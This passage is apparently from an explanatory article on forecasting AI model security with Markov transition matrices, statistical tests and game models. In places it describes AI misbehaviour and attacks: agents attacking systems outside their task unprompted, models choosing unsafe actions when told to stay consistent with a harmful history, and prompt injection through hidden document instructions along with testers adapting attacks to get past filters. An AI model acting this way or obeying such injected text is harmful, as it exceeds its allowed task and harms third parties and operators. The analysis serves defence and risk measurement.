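A release matrix also gives every safe prompt the same 0.02 chance of becoming unsafe. In the accuracy study, some correct answers were more likely than others to become wrong after an update. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been less confident about a randomly chosen lost answer than about a randomly chosen retained one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%, little better than guessing.

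If security tests show a similar pattern, the analyst could split "safe" into "firmly safe" and "barely safe", for instance by running each prompt ten times. Prompts that succeed against the assistant once in ten attempts should probably have a separate row in the transition matrix.

The study also tested using the old model for the 10% of questions most likely to suffer from an update. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three reported cases, by 1.8 points. In the other two, it lost at least as many correct answers as it recovered. Keeping the old model available would also mean keeping its security vulnerabilities.

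#### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Application developers often rely on behaviour they never asked for. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements, such as mentioning customer support information, across three tasks and several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements, then measured how often the output met each one.

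Performance fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. Compliance with requirements that the prompt did not state dropped by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that readers could skim.

These requirements mostly concern content and style, but a company might rely in the same way on its assistant's tendency not to repeat customers' addresses. Writing the rule into the assistant's instructions should make this behavior more durable, but Yang and colleagues found that performance can drop by as much as 19% as a prompt states more requirements. The company would have to choose which rules to state and test the others after each update.

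### Replacing rows of the matrix

When part of a system changes, the analyst can keep the rows that still apply. Elija Perrier describes this approach in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, for organisations that introduce AI into an existing process. Each probability in the new matrix is the old one plus or minus a shift:

pᵢⱼ(AI) = pᵢⱼ(non-AI) ± Δᵢⱼ

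The shifts in each row must add up to zero so that the row still sums to 1. For instance, if AI reduces the chance of a minor failure by 0.03 but adds a 0.005 chance of jumping straight to a major one, the chance of continuing to operate normally rises by 0.025. If AI can fail in a way that the old process couldn't, the analyst adds a state, with its own row and column.

Perrier tried the method on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The Markov simulation gave these results:

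| | Average loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39.57 | 4% | 129.83 |
| AI in some stages | 40.36 | 6% | 165.64 |
| AI in every stage | 43.94 | 11% | 210.77 |

The paper concludes that AI typically lowers average losses but makes rare, severe ones worse. In this table, however, the average loss rises too. Average losses were lower with AI in a second simulation of the same business, which used continuous quantities instead of states. All the inputs are hypothetical, so the results illustrate how to make the comparison and are not evidence about AI.

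The shifts are the hard part to estimate. Perrier suggests starting with a "lookalike", the known behaviour of a similar system, and revising it as data arrive. For a new version of the assistant, the obvious lookalike is the old version. The company could give the old E row the weight of ten earlier weeks, as in the smoothing example, so that the new version's record soon outweighs it. In an appendix, Perrier also suggests asking a language model to invent observations when real ones are scarce. Invented observations would add no evidence about real failures, and treating them as data would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

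#### When the old version is a poor guide

An AI system's old version can be a very poor guide to how its new version behaves. Suppose testers give each version a routine task in a simulated network and count how often it attacks systems outside the task without being asked to. The old version might do so in 6% of runs and the new version in 30%.

If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in five runs is 27% for the old version and 83% for the new one. An analyst who reused the old version's probability for the new one would underestimate the chance of an attack in a single run by a factor of about five.

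If the testers had switched off the filters meant to catch dangerous activity, the 30% would describe the model without some of its defences, so it should not be used unadjusted in the matrix of a deployed assistant. It also would not correspond to the example's move from E to B, because no outside attacker is involved. The matrix would need a separate state for an agent that can attack third parties unprompted.

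### Why "sound" cannot be permanent

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Guardrails here means all the rules, filters and monitoring that keep an AI system within its operator's policy. If the argument is right, a Markov chain should not treat Sound as an absorbing state, which the system would never leave, even after a new version fixes every known weakness. IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026, and in June NIST, where Vassilev works, presented it as a mathematical proof that AI security needs continual monitoring and updating.

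The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It has four steps:

1. Take the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
2. For a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
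3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some prompt. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that prompt. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n.
4. A short program would then have produced a prompt that no short program can produce. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement.

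The unprovable statement is about how far a program can compress a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that generates it. Rejecting every prompt would stop all attacks, although it would make the assistant useless. A convincing theorem would have to show that no filter can block all harmful prompts while allowing the legitimate ones.

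The practical advice has better support from experience than from the proof. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends three measures, which correspond to different parts of the S/E/B matrix:

- Testers should search constantly for new attacks, so that an exposure begins with a private bypass instead of a public one.
- Developers should keep updating the guardrails, which raises the 0.60 chance of moving from E to S.
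- Operators should limit the damage of a breach and recover quickly, which lowers its cost and raises the 0.50 chance of moving from B to S.

Treating even a few repairs as permanent would distort the forecast. If the analyst assumed that one repair in ten left the assistant secure forever, the chance that an assistant starting in S would ever be breached would fall from 100% to 45%, even though the weekly risk to assistants still in the ordinary S state would not change.

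The example avoids this mistake by defining Sound to mean only that nobody has a working attack, even though one may exist. The entry for staying in S must then be less than 1, but Vassilev's argument gives no value for it. An undiscovered bypass could have a weekly chance of exposure of 0.05 or 0.00001. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can afford, which would reduce the chance of exposure but not to zero. If the company stopped updating, that chance would probably rise as attackers learned more, so the matrix would change even if the model did not, much as it does in the attack-graph models that analysts recalculate every day.

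## Testing whether the model can be trusted

A transition matrix produces a forecast whether or not its assumptions hold, so a reviewer should test it before a company relies on it. Testing the Markov property first makes sense, because a poor set of states will also spoil the later checks. The reviewer can then check how stable the matrix is, how accurate its forecasts are and how attackers respond.

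### Whether history matters

Under the Markov property, an exposed assistant has the same chance of a breach whether it was Sound or Exposed the week before. Suppose a company has records of 300 exposed weeks from a fleet of similar assistants:

| Week before | Breached next week | Not breached next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Exposed | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

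The overall breach rate is 5%, as in the example matrix, but it is 3% after a sound week and 9% after an exposed one. If the week before made no difference, the expected numbers of breaches would be 10 and 5, and the expected numbers of weeks without one would be 190 and 95. A chi-squared test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

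χ² = 4²/10 + 4²/5 + 4²/190 + 4²/95 ≈ 5.05

The table has one degree of freedom, because one cell and the totals determine the other three. Chance alone would produce a statistic this large about 2.5% of the time, so history probably matters here.

*Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) sets out tests of this kind. *Exact Probabilities and Asymptotic Relationships for Some Statistics from m-th Order Markov Chains* (Goodman, 1958) shows that testing how many past states the next state depends on reduces to ordinary tests of independence in such tables. The full test uses one table per present state, with previous states as rows and next states as columns, and adds up the tables' test statistics. The zeros in the example matrix leave five degrees of freedom. If everything except the breach rate behaved as the Markov property predicts, the summed statistic would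 be about 9 and the p-value about 0.11, so the full test could easily miss the effect. Testing the E-to-B entry alone is more sensitive, but the reviewer has to choose that entry before looking at the data.

The 2.5% is an approximation, and according to *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013), this approximation often fails when data are scarce. Fisher's exact test, which uses the probability of every possible table with the same totals, gives 4.5% for these counts. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) applies the same idea to a whole history by comparing the recorded sequence with every other sequence that has the same transition counts. If the chain is Markov, all these sequences are equally likely. One short example in the paper has 80 such sequences, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1/80. For longer records, *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* uses random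 samples of the sequences instead of listing them all.

The usual remedy is to split E into "newly exposed" and "still exposed". Suppose both have a 0.35 chance of remaining exposed:

| State this week | To S | To still exposed | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Still exposed | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Splitting E barely changes the mean time to a first breach from S, which falls from 280 weeks to 275. But the chance that an exposure ends in a breach is now 7.8% in its first week and 13.8% if it has lasted longer, whereas the old matrix gave 7.7% for both. A company that wanted only the long-run average could probably keep E as a single state, but it would need the split to decide which exposure to fix first.

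Before splitting the state, the reviewer should rule out differences between assistants as the explanation. Each assistant is exposed for fewer than four weeks a year, so collecting 300 exposed weeks takes about 80 assistant-years, and the records must come from many assistants. Suppose half of new exposures occur in well-run assistants, with a 0.20 chance of staying exposed and a 0.02 chance of a breach, and half in badly run ones, with chances of 0.50 and 0.08. The average breach rate rises from 5% in the first week to 6.3% in the second because badly run assistants are more likely to stay exposed, even though each assistant is memoryless. In that case, separate matrices for the two groups would be a better remedy than splitting the state. Closer log checks after a recorded breach can also make a memoryless assistant appear to have memory.

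#### History in an AI agent's log

AI agents give more reason to doubt the Markov property, because a language model usually reads a log of earlier actions before choosing the next one. Dhodapkar and Pishori's test rejected the property for their agent. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which an agent had already taken three actions, and asked each model to choose the next from two safe and two unsafe options. After three harmful actions, four of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI still chose a safe option every time. When their instructions also told them to stay consistent with past conduct, the same four chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The instruction had little effect without the harmful history. After three safe actions, no model chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time.

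A further experiment varied how many of the earlier actions were harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unsafe choice in 44% of scenarios when only the latest action was harmful, and in 98% when the latest two were. GPT-5.5's rate rose from at most 3% to 76%. A chain whose state recorded only the latest action would assign the same probability of an unsafe choice to both cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one harmful action raised the rate from 4% to 100%, so the latest action might be a sufficient state for that model.

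Rodríguez Salgado varied the history only when the added instruction was present, and wrote all the scenarios by hand. The results show that earlier behaviour can influence what an agent does, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. An analyst could add the number of earlier harmful actions to the state, and should fit a separate matrix for each set of instructions, because one sentence changed the probabilities so much.

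### Whether the matrix is stable

An analyst who pools records from two periods assumes that the same matrix held in both. Suppose the fleet had 1,000 sound weeks before a new tool arrived, 50 of which led to an exposure, and 1,000 afterwards, 75 of which did. A chi-squared test on these counts gives 5.33 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.02. To compare whole matrices, the reviewer calculates

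χ² = Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ(t)[p̂ᵢⱼ(t) − p̂ᵢⱼ]² / p̂ᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ(t) is the number of moves out of state i in period t, p̂ᵢⱼ(t) is the probability of moving from state i to state j estimated from that period, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the same probability estimated from all periods combined. With two periods, the example has four degrees of freedom, one for each transition probability that is free to vary.

*Using ODA to Confirm a First Order Markov Steady State Process* (Yarnold, 2018) describes checking whether a process has reached a steady state by comparing consecutive matrices. However, the matrix can be constant before the process reaches a steady state. An assistant that starts in S can follow the same matrix from its first week, but the probabilities of finding it in S, E or B take about ten weeks to settle.

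Passing the test is weak evidence when data are scarce. A company needs about 435 exposed weeks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the E-to-B probability has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. One assistant would take 118 years to accumulate 435 exposed weeks. With 40 exposed weeks in each period, the test would detect the doubling only about 13% of the time. Detecting the same doubling in the S-to-E probability takes 435 sound weeks per period, which one assistant would accumulate in about nine years, so a small company can test the S row long before the E row.

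*Markov chain Monte Carlo test of toric homogeneous Markov chains* (2010) recommends conditional tests, which hold certain observed totals fixed, when the sample is not large. It tests a slightly broader family of models than chains with a constant matrix. Rejecting that family therefore also rejects a constant matrix, but if the test does not reject the family, the matrix may still not be constant.

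The result also depends on where the reviewer divides the record. Kang and Spedicato, in *Various functions to perform statistical inference of DTMC*, document software that tests both the Markov property and stability. The stability test takes the number of blocks as a setting. Equal blocks are convenient, but a change of model rarely falls on a boundary between them. If a year's record is cut into halves and a new model doubles the exposure rate after 39 weeks, the second half will show an increase of only 50%. It is better to cut the record at known changes, such as a new model, tool or filter.

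An unstable matrix can also fail the memory test. If attackers become more successful in the same month that repairs slow down, most of the long exposures will come from the more dangerous period, and exposures will seem to become riskier the longer they last. The reviewer should therefore repeat the memory test within each period before splitting a state.

If the transition probabilities have changed over time, the analyst can fit a separate matrix for each period and forecast with the latest one, scaling down the older counts so that they carry only as much weight as a few weeks of data. If the changes are frequent and hard to predict, giving each probability a range wide enough to cover all the recent periods is safer than relying on any single matrix.

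### Whether forecasts come true

A matrix can pass both tests and still forecast badly, for instance because conditions have changed since the period it was fitted to. The analyst can check forecasts directly by fitting the matrix to records up to a certain date, recording its forecasts and comparing them with what happens next. A test on randomly chosen weeks is easier to pass, because the analyst may then fit the matrix to weeks after a new attack appeared and test it on weeks just before.

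A forecast is calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. In the table of 300 exposed weeks, a flat forecast of 5% is perfectly calibrated overall, because 15 of the weeks led to a breach. But it is too high for newly exposed assistants and too low for the others, so the reviewer should also check calibration within each group.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of individual forecasts. If fₜ is the forecast probability and oₜ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the score over n forecasts is

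(1/n) Σₜ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Lower is better. Three ways of forecasting the 15 breaches get these scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No breach, ever | 0.0500 |
| 5% in every exposed week | 0.0475 |
| 3% if newly exposed, 9% if still exposed | 0.0467 |

All three scores look good, including the one for a forecast that is useless to a security team. When events are rare, most of the score comes from weeks when nothing happened, so the reviewer should compare a model's score with that of a forecast that always gives the average rate. Compared this way, splitting E improves the score by only 1.7%, even though it raises the forecast for some weeks from 5% to 9%. The comparison also favors the split, because it tests the split on the same 300 weeks used to estimate the 3% and the 9%.

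The logarithmic score, the average log-likelihood from the test of SafetyDrift, penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The penalty is infinite if a forecast gives an event zero probability and the event then happens. The example matrix gives a direct move from S to B zero probability, so a single confirmed case would refute the matrix.

Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. If 5% is the correct probability, 100 later exposed weeks will usually contain between 1 and 10 breaches, so 9 breaches would not be strong evidence against it. Longer forecasts are even harder to check. A company that forecasts the chance of a breach within the next year, every week, will have 52 forecasts after a year, but they cover heavily overlapping periods, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent tests.

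Data on AI agents are easier to collect, but it is easy to test a model on cases that are nearly the same as those it was fitted to. Two runs of the same task are much more alike than runs of two different tasks, so a model can score well on a test run just because another run of that task was in the fitting data. The reviewer should keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split, and likewise all weeks of data from one assistant. It also helps to compare the model with a simple forecast, such as the category-only rule that did about as well as the SafetyDrift monitor.

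If events forecast at 5% happen 8% of the time in later data, the analyst can refit the matrix with the new records included. The refitted matrix then needs another test on even later records, because the new ones were used to fit it.

### Whether the attacker reacts

Past records describe attackers' responses to past defences. Suppose the company has logged 100 attempts against exposed assistants, 80 through instructions hidden in documents and 20 through forged customer accounts. It is considering a document filter that would stop all of the 80 and none of the 20, or tighter limits on the assistant's tools that would stop half of each. If the chance of a breach is proportional to the number of attempts that get through, the two defences compare as follows:

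| Defence | E to B if attackers repeat themselves | Mean time to first breach from S | E to B if they all switch to the weaker point | Mean time to first breach from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.01 | 1,320 weeks | 0.05 | 280 weeks |
| Tool limits | 0.025 | 540 weeks | 0.025 | 540 weeks |

Replaying the old attempts makes the filter look more than twice as good. If every attacker who used documents switches to forged accounts, the filter achieves nothing. The filter is the better choice only if fewer than 37.5% of them switch. That share is hard to predict because some attackers will give up and others will keep using a tool that no longer works.

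Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, simulated an attacker who changes tactics while a defender decides which software vulnerabilities to patch first. The defender's ranking starts from the ratio

(value of the asset × share of the value lost × likelihood of exploitation) / cost of the patch

A likelihood based on past exploitation can become wrong as soon as the defender acts on it. The simulated defender therefore revises the ranking as new threat reports arrive and the attacker's behaviour changes. Because both players are simulated, the study can't show how often real attackers' reactions would make a fixed ranking wrong.

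#### What a game model adds

CyGATE treats the attacker and the defender as players who each see only part of the system. A state records the stage of the attack, which vulnerabilities have patches, which machines the attacker controls and what the defender has detected. The probability of each transition depends on both players' actions, so the attacker can choose a different target after a patch. In a Markov decision process, only one side chooses actions.

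In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a defence and the attacker then picks the best response. In the table, the company would therefore compare the worst outcome for each defence and choose the tool limits. Phetmanee et al. (2025) use repeated Stackelberg games to calculate figures such as the minimum probability of a compromise. The analyst must specify the states, each side's actions, the payoffs and the transition probabilities, and the guarantees hold only if the players behave rationally.

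These assumptions are demanding because a game requires estimates of what attackers want, what they know and the resources each attack takes, while an ordinary matrix requires an estimate of how often they succeed. CyGATE's attacker, for instance, seeks assets of high business value, but an activist who wants to embarrass the company might choose differently. If the assumed payoffs are wrong, the calculated best response will be wrong too.

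An attacker may also mislead a defender who learns from experience. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) analyses an attacker who imitates a different type of attacker to draw a weaker response. An attacker targeting the assistant could stay quiet for a year while the company's estimate of the E-to-B probability falls and its managers relax the controls. The paper proposes that the defender choose in advance how to respond to each apparent type. But if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, no such plan can guarantee a better result than preparing for the worst case from the start.

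*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the chance that an agent breaks a security policy. The calculation assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the agent's tools fail, and the paper leaves testing this assumption outside its scope.

A company without a game model can still test for adaptation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that testing with attacks that ignore the defence can overstate security, and describes experiments with attacks adapted to the defence. The company could likewise tell its testers exactly how the document filter works and give them several weeks to get round it. Their success rate would give a cautious upper value for the E-to-B probability, which replayed attacks can't supply, because testers who know the filter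 have more information and motivation than most attackers.

### Verendel's critique

Vilhelm Verendel raised a broader objection in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009). He surveyed much of the work on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008 and classified it by its assumptions and by how researchers had validated it. He found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid. Few researchers had compared their methods with one another or with data from systems in use, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability engineering, with little evidence that those assumptions held for security. Verendel concluded that relying on such measurements carries its own risks. His thesis, *Some Problems in Quantified Security*, also discusses possible aims for future validation.

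The security writer Adam Shostack replied in a blog post, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack, 2010), that the hypothesis was too broad. He compared security with health, which has many aspects worth measuring even though nobody can represent it correctly as a whole. He also argued that a measurement can be useful without being correct, and suggested testing narrower claims, such as whether measurement helps a company reduce leaks of confidential information.

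A commenter named Russell defended the survey, saying that it criticised only attempts to measure security as a whole and left open whether future attempts might succeed. Another commenter, Cormac, who had heard Verendel present the paper, predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion, because researchers rarely asked what experiment would prove them wrong.

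Shostack's reply works well for individual entries in a matrix. A company can measure how quickly it repairs exposures and use that figure even if the rest of the model is poor. The reply is less helpful for a figure such as the 280 weeks to a first breach, which is the kind of overall measure that Verendel criticised. If such a figure is ten times too high, a company that relies on it could easily be worse off than one with no figure.

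Later work has only partly answered the critique. Abraham and Nair, Le and Hoang, and Pan and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with later breaches of a real system, and Dhodapkar and Pishori tested theirs only in a simulated environment. Cormac's prediction has remained correct long after 2019, at least for Markov models.

A transition matrix can be tested because later events can contradict its predictions. Under the example matrix, a fleet of 118 assistants should have about 435 exposed weeks and 22 breaches in a year. Few companies run that many similar assistants, so a proper test of the 0.05 weekly chance that an exposed assistant is breached would probably require several companies to share their breach records, including those they would rather not disclose.
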